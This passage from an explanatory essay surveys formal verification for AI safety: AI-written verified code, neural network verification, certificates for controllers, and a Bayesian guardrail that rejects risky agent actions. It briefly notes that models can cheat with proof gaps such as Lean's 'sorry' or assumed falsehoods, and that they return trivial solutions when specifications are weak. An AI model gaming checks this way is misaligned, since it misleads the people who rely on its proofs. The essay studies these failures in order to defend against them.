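2. A script inserts them into the original file and looks for known ways of cheating.
3. The verifier checks the file.
4. If it finds an error, the model gets the failed attempt and the error message, and tries again.

For example, the sum of [1] and [1] is [0, 1], which stands for two. A program that omits the final carry returns [0]. Its value is zero, so no valid proof can show that it is the sum. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the model. If a proof fails, the verifier reports which claim it couldn't establish, and the model can correct the program or try a different proof. It usually gets five attempts.

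The check for cheating is needed because verification languages let programmers leave gaps in unfinished proofs. In Lean, for example, the word "sorry" stands for a missing proof. A programmer can also tell some verifiers to assume something false, from which any claim follows. The script rejects such tricks, and the model cannot change the specification.

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. In Dafny and Verus, the model adds hints to the program and an automatic solver works out most of the logical steps. In Lean, the model has to direct the proof in much more detail. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that sets the same classical algorithms in all three, accordingly distinguishes a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus from a "search barrier" in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues tried nine models:

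| Language | Tasks solved by at least one model | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

The 82% that Tegmark cites for Dafny therefore counts a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model solved about two-thirds of the tasks. The tasks also differed partly between the three languages, so the table doesn't measure precisely how much harder Lean is. The researchers suspect that Lean is harder because models have seen it used mostly for mathematics, and that Verus is harder than Dafny because it deals with details such as numbers too large for the memory that holds them.

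Models wrote the programs easily but had more trouble with the proofs. In DafnyBench, an older benchmark, the program is already written and the model only has to add the missing hints for the proof. The best score by a single model on that benchmark rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% little more than a year later.

### Results in 2026

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a thesis supervised by Tegmark, reports much higher rates for Lean. Yao chose 423 tasks from the vericoding benchmark, excluding groups whose specifications were translated automatically from informal descriptions or came partly from code collected online. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of the chosen tasks in 2025. The newer GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under almost the same conditions, but without time to reason before it answered.

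Yao then let the model reason before answering, see all its earlier attempts instead of only the latest, and search Lean's library of proven theorems. With ten calls to the model per task, each either a search or an attempt, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks. With 50 calls, it solved 95.0%, leaving 21 unsolved. The hardest group was 62 tasks on arithmetic with the very large numbers that cryptography uses. GPT-5.4 solved 12 of these with ten calls and at least 41 with 50, since no more than 21 could have remained unsolved.

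OpenAI had already released a newer model than GPT-5.4 when Yao finished. Writing proofs for this kind of problem has become very cheap. The ten-call run cost about $65 at list prices, or roughly 26 cents per solved task, on favourable assumptions about reusing earlier text.

However, the benchmark's problems are small. Bursuc and colleagues say that typical tasks take fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions were more often wrong. Most tasks require a single function, whereas seL4's invariants connect every part of the kernel. A 95% score on such tasks therefore doesn't show that AI could produce another seL4. Yao calls for harder benchmarks based on modern code.

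Some harder or more realistic benchmarks already exist. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that a system that can revise its work solves substantially more of the difficult programming problems in LCB-Pro-Dafny than GPT-5.5 does in one attempt. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, where a model has to complete or repair Lean proofs within an existing project. This is closer to work on a real system, where each proof depends on code and theorems that other people wrote.

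### A sorting program that returns nothing

Better proof-writing does not help if the specification is wrong. In *IronSpec* (2024), Goldweber, Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a program that should sort a list of numbers. A beginner might specify it like this:

Each number in the output is less than or equal to the next one.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. For the input [1, 6, 7, 2], the output should be [1, 2, 6, 7]. But [1, 42, 100] also meets the specification, and so does the empty list, because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A program that always returns an empty list can therefore be proven to meet the specification, and it is much easier to write than a real sorting program.

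The specification has to connect the output to the input by requiring each number to appear equally often in both. If it only required the same numbers to appear in both, [2, 2, 1] could become [1, 2]. A specification can also demand too much. If it required the output to be identical to the input as well as sorted, no program could meet it for an unsorted list, and the engineer might spend days looking for a mistake in a correct program.

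In the vericoding experiments, models gave trivial solutions when specifications were weak. Bursuc and colleagues rightly don't count this as cheating, because the models did what the task required.

They inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from one language into another. About a quarter of the inspected solutions therefore had a valid proof of something other than what people originally wanted. The share of flawed specifications in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy and so appear more often among the successes.

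In a smaller experiment, adding a description in ordinary language did not raise the success rate. However, the experiment only measured whether programs met their formal specifications, so it could not show whether a description helped a model write the program people wanted when the specification was weak.

### Do reviewers notice?

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, explains why a specification cannot be proved right. The specification is formal, but what a person wants is not, so no algorithm can establish that they match. The usual answer is that specifications are short enough for people to read and check.

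Careful reviewers can still miss mistakes. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repetitions. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated check found that it didn't require the result to contain all the shared elements, so an empty list would pass, as in the sorting example. In the same evaluation, such checks found three specifications with wrong labels and two that were inconsistent because of copying mistakes, all of which the human reviewers had missed.

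Faults also occur in software that people use. Goldweber and colleagues examined the specifications of six real verified systems, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, and found ten bugs, at least one in each system. They also describe a blockchain program that had passed verification even though attackers could have spent the same money twice. Human reviewers had not noticed that part of its specification ruled nothing out.

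*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that random tests found gaps in 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code. This is close to the 9% that Bursuc and colleagues found by hand. Both figures come from benchmark problems, where the intended behaviour is usually simple, so they don't give a reliable rate for specifications in general.

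### Testing the specification

One way to look for gaps is to test the specification before anyone writes the program. Lahiri recommends taking an input with a known correct output and confirming that the specification accepts it. The tester then changes the output and counts how many wrong answers the specification rejects. For the beginner's sorting specification and the input [3, 1, 2], this might give:

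| Output | Correct? | Beginner's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [1, 3, 2] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 2] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 2, 4] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [] | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The beginner's version rejects only one in four wrong answers, so it is missing something. The score depends on which wrong answers the tester tries. If the tester had tried only [1, 3, 2], both versions would have scored 100%.

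When a program already has a proof, IronSpec uses a different method. It makes the specification slightly stricter and checks whether the proof still passes. For example, the specification for a sorting program might not require the output to be as long as the input. If the program really sorts, it will still pass when that requirement is added. IronSpec reports this to the engineer, who may realise that the original specification should have included it.

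But the engineer still has to judge each report. A program that sorts letters by date may also keep letters with the same date in their original order, and it may not matter whether it does. The method can also miss a gap in the specification when the program has the same fault. For example, a program that always returns an empty list doesn't meet the stricter requirement about length, so the proof fails and IronSpec reports nothing. Goldweber and colleagues therefore combine this method with a simpler check for outputs that the specification doesn't tie to the input, and with small proofs that engineers write about particular cases.

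*MutDafny* (2025) changes the program instead of the specification. If a deliberately altered program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak. The researchers tried this on 794 Dafny programs and then had to examine 284 surviving alterations by hand, which gives an idea of how much work automation leaves to people. Ordinary tests can also help. *AxDafny* translates its verified programs into Python and runs them on the original problems' test cases, which can expose a program that meets a poor specification but doesn't solve the problem.

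### Asking the person who knows

All these methods need someone who knows the right answer, and often the request is unclear. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], with one 2 left, or [1, 3, 4], with both gone, and only the person who made the request can say which is right.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, looks for such ambiguities automatically. A language model writes several candidate programs, and TiCoder searches for inputs for which their outputs differ. It then asks the user what the program should do with one of these inputs, so the user doesn't need to read any logic. If the program is meant to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards every candidate that gives this answer.

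In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the difference is large. The 40% figure also suggests that these developers were poor judges of AI-written code without help. TiCoder's questions can only cover differences between the candidate programs, so if every candidate reflects the same misreading of a request, the user never gets the question that would reveal the mistake.

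Specifying what a program should do is easier when people have already written it down in detail. Network standards, for example, define exactly which messages are valid. A system called 3DGen uses AI to turn such documents into formal specifications, from which a verified tool generates programs that read the messages safely. It has done this for 20 standard formats, including the one computers use to look up internet addresses. People still have to make sure the formal specification is right, but they can do so by comparing it with the original document.

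AI can also draft specifications for ordinary software. In tests on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an older automatic tool had missed.

Lahiri concedes that most of these results concern small, self-contained functions. Real software stores data, reacts to events at unpredictable times and depends on other programs, and it is less clear how to specify these behaviors. For software that learns from data, he asks what it would even mean to state a condition the result must satisfy.

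## Proofs about neural networks and the controllers built from them

For some trained networks, the safety condition is easy to state. For example, a network that computes turn instructions for an aircraft should never output "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is coming straight at it. Proving this is hard because the proof has to bound the results of the network's arithmetic for every input the condition covers, whereas a proof about ordinary code can follow steps that a programmer wrote.

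### Bounding a network with two units

Most of these proofs concern networks built from units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. A tiny network might have one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The specification is that y never exceeds 0.6.

The quickest method calculates a range for each part. The first unit outputs between 0 and 1. The second receives between −0.5 and 0.5, so it outputs between 0 and 0.5. The largest difference between these ranges is 1 − 0 = 1, and this bound is too weak to prove the specification. The bound is correct, but it combines x = 1 in the first unit with an x of at most 0.5 in the second, although both units receive the same x. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" by allowing too much, but work well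 in practice.

Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is larger, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So y never exceeds 0.5, and the specification holds.

Modern tools try to avoid such splits by replacing the second unit with a straight line that never lies above it, such as α(x − 0.5) with any α from 0 to 1. Then y is at most x − α(x − 0.5), which never exceeds 1 − α/2 for x between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives the useless bound of 1, but α = 1 gives 0.5 without any split. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called α,β-CROWN that adjusts such lines throughout a network to tighten the bound, and splits the problem into cases only when the lines are not good enough.

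The difficulty also depends on how a network computes its output. For x between 0 and 1, the network y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x) gives the same outputs as the first network. Its single unit outputs a value between 0 and 0.5, so the quickest method proves that y is at most 0.5. The textbook discusses theorems showing that such substitutes exist much more generally, but the substitutes are likely to be exponentially large.

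### Why the cases multiply

A ReLU is "on" if its input is positive and "off" otherwise. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and finding its maximum is routine. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations, and a proof by cases may have to cover them all. In the two-unit network, most combinations never occur because both units depend on the same x. If ten units each receive a separate input that can be positive or negative, all 1,024 combinations occur.

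Good tools skip most cases, but probably no tool can always do so. One benchmark in the competition turns logic puzzles into networks. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether a list of variables can be set to true or false to satisfy a set of rules. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) then outputs 1 if a and b are false and c is true, and 0 otherwise, so it detects any violation of the rule "a or b or not c". The expression ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it detects inputs that are neither true nor false.

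Proving that this network always detects a violation amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. The largest puzzles in the benchmark have 100 variables, which allow about 10^30 combinations of values. Every known algorithm that can solve all puzzles of this type takes exponential time in the worst case.

Proofs become much easier if the input hardly varies. When x ranges only from 0.7 to 0.8, both units in the first network stay on, so there is only one case to check. This is why so many proofs about large networks concern small changes to a single input.

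### From ACAS Xu to 138 million parameters

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard early example. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs that can be on or off in about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Each network receives five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a tool that extends a standard algorithm for linear constraints and considers a ReLU's on and off cases separately only when it has to. They used it to check ten properties of these networks. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per check.

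The competition shows how far the field has moved since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams, and there were eleven a year later. The smallest of the 2026 networks had about 100 parameters, the numbers that determine what a network does, and the largest had 138 million. Some examples:

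| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone settles at its target from anywhere in a given region |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | Slightly reworded versions of a sentence get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advisory suits the position of the other aircraft |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 255 leaves the label unchanged |
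| Power-flow predictor | 4,000–680,000 | The predicted grid settings break physical limits by no more than a tolerance |
| Image generator | 500,000–68 million | A second network judges the vehicle in the image to be at about the requested distance |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one, several or all pixels leave the label unchanged |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property for 1,982 of them and found a counterexample for 1,182. The high success rate does not mean that verification is nearly solved, because almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers and only 18 concern the largest network. Parameter count is also a poor measure of difficulty. A change to a single pixel may leave nearly all of a huge network's units fixed, while a logic puzzle with a few thousand parameters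 can be very hard.

Most of the image properties are local. Proving one shows that a particular photograph of a dog keeps its label under small changes, but the proof doesn't cover other photographs. The ACAS Xu properties are broader, since each covers a range of positions and speeds. But each concerns a single advisory, and proving that two aircraft stay apart also requires a model of how they move.

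Engineers can train networks so that it is easier to prove things about them, but this still reduces accuracy substantially. Ladner and colleagues report that an image classifier trained in this way for changes of up to 2 on the 255-point scale labelled 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label survives such changes for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8, the figures for a classifier of the same design were only 57.2% and 35.5%. Tegmark and Omohundro's hope that proofs need not reduce performance depends on replacing the network with ordinary code.

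Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. A last-minute bug contributed to 955 such cases in one tool, and the winner had one. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample. But when a tool reports that a property holds, people have to trust it, because the competition doesn't yet require a proof that a small program could check. The organisers want to require such proofs in the longer term. Checkable proofs matter more now that AI writes verifiers too. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and it had no recorded wrong results.

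Rounding adds another gap, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while computers round each result. If the limit for y in the two-unit network were exactly 0.5, a rounding error could push y over it on one machine and not on another. The organisers fixed the software version so that everyone gets the same answer, but they acknowledge that this can't settle borderline cases for other machines.

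### Shorter proofs about a small transformer

A language model has to behave well on prompts nobody has collected, so proving local properties would not be enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove something about a network's behaviour on all its inputs, using a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Transformers process a sequence of tokens, such as words or numbers, and use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each token influences the result.

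The model receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer and about 8,300 parameters, based on the dimensions given. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This is a valid proof, but the method is impractical for real language models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the number of possible inputs has more than 4,800 digits. Gross and colleagues wanted to find out whether understanding a model makes shorter proofs possible. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

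The researchers first worked out how the model finds the largest number. The attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, and the model copies whichever number receives the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This structure means the proof can check only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) rather than every sequence. If the model is right on all the simple sequences related to one with more different numbers, it must be right on that one too. Otherwise the proof counts the more varied sequence as an error, even if the model gets it right. Still shorter proofs group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

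| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding bounds | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The next reduction is only sixteenfold and loses another 25 points, because the explanation of the model is inexact and the proof must allow for the most damage each unexplained remainder could do.

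The trick in the last row addresses the same problem as in the two-unit network. Suppose one part of a model contributes y and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 10, so the sum is always zero. Adding the two separate minimums gives 0 − 10 = −10, because the first assumes y = 0 and the second assumes y = 10. Combining the terms that depend on y before taking the minimum gives the correct value. In the small transformer the dependence is only approximate, but combining the terms still doubles the proven accuracy.

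Gross and colleagues see the accumulation of small errors as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. If every layer adds an error of 0.001 and can double the error it receives, the worst-case total after 12 layers is about 4.1. In practice the errors may mostly cancel, but no one can use this in a proof without knowing why they cancel. Some proof strategies approximated parts of the small transformer too crudely and could guarantee an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

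A guarantee about average accuracy also has limited value for safety. A bound of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 17 million inputs and doesn't identify them. The same method could bound the rate of a dangerous output if someone can define that output formally.

### What nobody has proven about language models

Follow-up work supports the link between understanding and proof length. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of small mathematical networks into proofs, and a better explanation gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs. But people had to devise each proof by hand, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

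*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this. Researchers train a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of features. A general recipe then turns this description into a proof, carrying an error bound from each layer to the next. Most of the experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The recipe gives a meaningful bound for some parts of the model but not for the whole, because features interact in ways the description leaves out. Training the crosscoder to concentrate on one feature at a time reduces the error but makes the description less accurate. The paper concludes that the method is "not yet practically applicable to large models".

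In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads in GPT-2 itself, the parts that determine which tokens influence the result. They tested whether the same token stays the most influential when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer as detectors of repeated names. At the smallest change tested, Zhang and colleagues could certify this for one of these heads on all 60 test sentences, but for the other on only one. This is useful because inspecting ordinary sentences doesn't reveal how fragile the second head is.

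The certificates, however, only cover changes much smaller than replacing a single token. The changes are 0.001 to 0.002 in size, which Zhang and colleagues put at 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Their results for GPT-2 as a whole also depend on an error estimate from samples, which they double for safety. They found no counterexamples in 450 checks, but this evidence doesn't prove the results. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases, although a search for counterexamples suggests the true share could be as high as 90.9%.

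At the scale of GPT-2, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one behaviour, closing a quotation with the right mark. The result concerns a component that the researchers constructed, not the mechanism GPT-2 had learned. It applies only to a declared set of prompts, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set.

A more modest option is to verify a small filter in front of a large model. VNN-COMP includes sentence classifiers of this kind for recognising when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot and for recognising certain medical questions. An unverified language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which are treated as a point in space. The researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains all their points, and ask for a proof that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The proof doesn't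 show that a new rewording will fall inside the box.

None of this work proves that a language model avoids a particular kind of answer on every prompt. GPT-3, released in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition. A model's output also becomes part of its next input, so a proof about a whole conversation has to bound errors over hundreds of steps. Even if faster computers solved both problems, someone would still have to define "harmful" precisely enough for a verifier to use.

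### Certificates for controllers

Proofs about controllers can avoid some of these difficulties. A controller's task is to keep a physical system out of certain states, so a proof can be about how the system moves and may not need to explain the network. For the water tank, the relevant quantity was the level minus 98 litres, which starts at or below zero and which no step can make positive. A function with these properties is called a barrier certificate. Here "certificate" means a function whose properties imply safety, not the record of a proof.

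When chance plays a role, engineers can use a supermartingale, a quantity that does not rise on average. They look for a function V of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- V is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every other state, the average of V after the next step is no higher than V is now.
- V starts at 0.01.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1%. Suppose we run the system many times and stop each run as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average of V over all runs can never exceed 0.01. If a share p of the runs has become unsafe, those runs contribute at least p × 1 to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So p is at most 0.01, however long the system runs.

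Suppose gusts move a hovering drone by one metre every second, towards a wall with probability 1/3 and away from it with probability 2/3. If d is the distance to the wall in metres, V = 1/2^d is a suitable function. It equals 1 at the wall. A gust towards the wall doubles V and a gust away halves it, so its average after the next gust is

1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2 = V.

A drone that starts 7 metres away has V = 1/128, so the probability that it ever hits the wall is at most 0.8%.

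If a fence 20 metres from the wall stops the drone from drifting any further, V can still double at the fence but can't halve, so on average it rises by a third. The certificate rightly fails there, because if the drone hovers for ever, a long enough run of bad gusts will eventually push it into the wall. For a limited flight, the engineer can still bound the risk by adding up the increases. Each second at the fence adds about 0.0000003 on average, so an hour adds at most 0.0011, and the probability of a collision within the hour is at most 0.9%.

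V is harder to guess for a real drone, so engineers train a second network to compute it, and a verifier checks the conditions in every state of the region. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve contains such problems for barrier-type certificates. It combines the certificate, the controller and the system's movements into one network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The systems have only two to six state variables. Dividing each variable's range into 100 parts produces 10,000 cells with two variables and a trillion with six. Tools can check many cells at once, but this growth still makes it hard to cover a system as large as a whole city's traffic.

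If the controller is too large to include in the proof, engineers can put it inside a shield that checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary, like the verifier and backup for the water tank. The shield could allow an action only if V does not rise on average, a check that requires only V and a model of how the system moves. The gatekeeper in ARIA's original plan would use certificates of this kind.

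A shield that strict would never let the drone approach the wall, even from 100 metres away. The engineer can relax it by allowing a fixed total increase in V during the flight, which adds the same amount to the bound on the risk. With a total of 0.01, the drone can fly from the fence to a point 7 metres from the wall once, which uses up 0.0078. If it retreats and tries again, the shield will stop it on the way. The guarantee makes the drone less useful, but the engineer can see by how much and decide whether relaxing the shield is worth the extra risk.

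### A model that proves each answer

A shield suits systems that move through states. For models that answer questions, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues propose something similar in *Models that prove their own correctness* (2025). They train a model to prove to a fixed checker that its answer is right, and people use the answer only if the checker accepts it. For every input, the checker must reject a wrong answer with high probability, whatever argument comes with it. This guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the network or how it was trained. Training affects only how often the model produces an answer the checker accepts.

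In their experiment, a small transformer had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that it was correct. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof consists of the numbers −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides every sum of their multiples. One such sum is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, it could not find a proof, because every such sum is a multiple of 6. The model failed the check fairly often when it had learned only from finished proofs, but it passed on most inputs once the training examples included intermediate steps.

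Random checks can verify an answer with much less work than computing it. Suppose a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the result is C. The checker chooses a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. The probability that a wrong answer passes 20 independent rounds is less than one in a million.

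This approach works only if someone can define a right answer in a form the checker can use. That is possible for a divisor, and for a program with a formal specification, as in the experiments with AI-written code. Nobody has such a definition for medical advice. When a model can't prove its answer, the user has no usable answer, which may be acceptable in a calculation but not in a moving vehicle.

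### What the operator must supply

The drone's operator has to define the safe region. The proof covers only collisions with the wall, so it doesn't protect a person standing below. The bound also depends on where the drone starts. If someone launches it 3 metres from the wall instead of 7, V starts at 1/8 and the bound rises from 0.8% to 12.5%, although the proof is still correct.

The operator also needs a model of how the drone responds to its controls and the wind. If gusts towards the wall have a probability of 0.4 instead of 1/3, the chance of eventually hitting it from 7 metres is 5.9%, more than seven times the proven limit. At 0.5 or above, the drone is certain to hit the wall eventually. The drone benchmark in VNN-COMP raises the same problem, because its model of the drone is itself a trained network that only approximates the usual equations of flight. The verifier can prove that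 the controller stabilises this approximation, but only measurements can show how closely a real drone follows it.

The shield needs a fallback for when it rejects an action. Flying away from the wall requires power and free space, and landing could injure someone below. The operator has to choose a fallback and show that it keeps V from rising in every state where it might take over. If no action can do that in some state, such as when the drone is above a motorway with a nearly empty battery, the operator has to count that state as unsafe too and keep the drone from reaching it.

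## A Bayesian overseer that rejects risky actions

The certificate for the hovering drone relied on a single model of the wind, and a modest error in that model made the real risk seven times the proven limit. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start with many models and don't assume anyone knows which is right. Their method checks individual actions rather than proving anything about the agent itself. Before each action, a guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm, and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold.

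The overseer checks one action at a time because nobody can test an AI system in every possible situation, and the safety of a single action may be easier to assess. The "oracle" is whatever supplies the posterior and each hypothesis's prediction of harm. The mathematics assumes it exists, and Bengio hopes to build it as Scientist AI. In a forum post with the same title, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), one of the co-authors describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" more than a formal proof of safety. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

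### Three hypotheses about a water main

Suppose an AI agent runs a town's water supply and proposes to raise the pressure in an old main overnight. Harm means that the main bursts. Three hypotheses fit the data so far:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Predicted risk of a burst | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The main is worn | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| The main is cracked | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

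The products add up to 0.0229, so the average risk is about 2.3%. More than three-quarters of it comes from the crack, even though that is the least likely of the three possibilities.

If 2% of mains with this history really are cracked, 2.3% is the right figure to use. But the 2% depends on the prior, which somebody chose. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority. The highest risk any member predicts, however, is at least as high as the right member's figure. But on a large enough committee, somebody will always predict a disaster, so a useful rule has to exclude theories that have become too implausible without excluding the true one.

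### Data from an unchanging source

The simpler result is for independent data, where every observation comes from the same distribution and does not depend on earlier ones, as with rolls of a die. It assumes that the set of hypotheses is countable, that no two of them make identical predictions, and that the true one has a prior probability above zero. The posterior probability of the true hypothesis then approaches 1 as data accumulate.

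This happens because observations favour the truth on average. The flow meter on the water tank had a warning light that came on in 80% of minutes with the large pump and in 5% with the small one. If the pump is large, each minute with the light on multiplies the odds that it is large by 16, and each minute without it divides them by 4.75. Minutes with the light on are four times as common as minutes without it, so in the long run the odds grow by a factor of about 6.7 per minute.

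The guardrail picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, and uses that hypothesis's prediction as the bound. Once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, the bound can't be lower than the true hypothesis's prediction, because any hypothesis with a larger product must predict more harm. For the water main, the crack has the largest product, so the bound is 0.9.

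The theorem guarantees that the true hypothesis will eventually become the most probable, but not when, and until then the bound may be too low. Assuming independent data is also unrealistic for an agent that learns, because what it learns changes its actions, which change the data it sees next.

### Data that depend on the past

Without independence, the posterior of the true hypothesis may never approach 1. If nobody ever raises the pressure, for example, the data may never show whether a main is sound or cracked. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on the weaker fact that evidence rarely counts strongly against the truth. For any δ above zero, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.

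The pumps can illustrate why. Suppose the large pump is in the tank and has a prior of 0.1. Let W be 1 divided by its posterior, so that W starts at 10. After a light, the posterior is 0.64 and W is 1.5625. After a minute without a light, the posterior is about 0.023 and W is 43.75. The average of W after one minute is

0.8 × 1.5625 + 0.2 × 43.75 = 10.

Like V in the drone's certificate, W does not rise on average, so the same argument applies. The probability that W ever reaches 200 is at most 10/200, or 5%. So with probability at least 95%, the posterior of the large pump always stays above 0.005.

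The guardrail can use this to decide which hypotheses to ignore. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The bound on risk is the highest risk that any kept hypothesis predicts. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never drops the true hypothesis and the bound is never below the true risk.

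### Where the cut-off falls

For the water main, the guardrail always keeps "sound", because it comes first. The ratio for "worn" is 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082, and the ratio for "cracked" is 0.02/1. If the three hypotheses started with equal priors of 1/3, the options are:

| Cut-off α | Hypotheses kept | Bound on the risk | Confidence the theorem can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.082 | Sound | 0.1% | Below 76% |
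| Above 0.02, up to 0.082 | Sound, worn | 5% | Below 94% |
| 0.02 or less | All three | 90% | Any level below 100%, if α is small enough |

The last column follows from the condition on α. Dropping the crack requires α to be above 0.02, and α must also be below δ/3, so δ must be above 0.06.

With a harm threshold of 3%, a guardrail that used the average of 2.3% would let the agent raise the pressure, but one with α = 0.05 would not. If the company raised the threshold to 10%, the guardrail with α = 0.05 would also allow it, but one with α = 0.01 would still reject it. The company has to choose α before it sees the posteriors, because the stated confidence no longer applies if it then picks a value just high enough to exclude the crack hypothesis.

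Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no cut-off. The bound is the largest product divided by δ times the prior of the truth. At 95% confidence this gives 0.018/(0.05/3) = 1.08 for the main, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

### The truth has to be on the list

All these results require the true hypothesis to have some prior weight, and choosing α requires a lower bound on that weight. A very broad prior makes this bound tiny. If each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior, a true hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10^−301. The cut-off must be even smaller, so the guardrail has to keep almost every hypothesis that the data do not flatly contradict.

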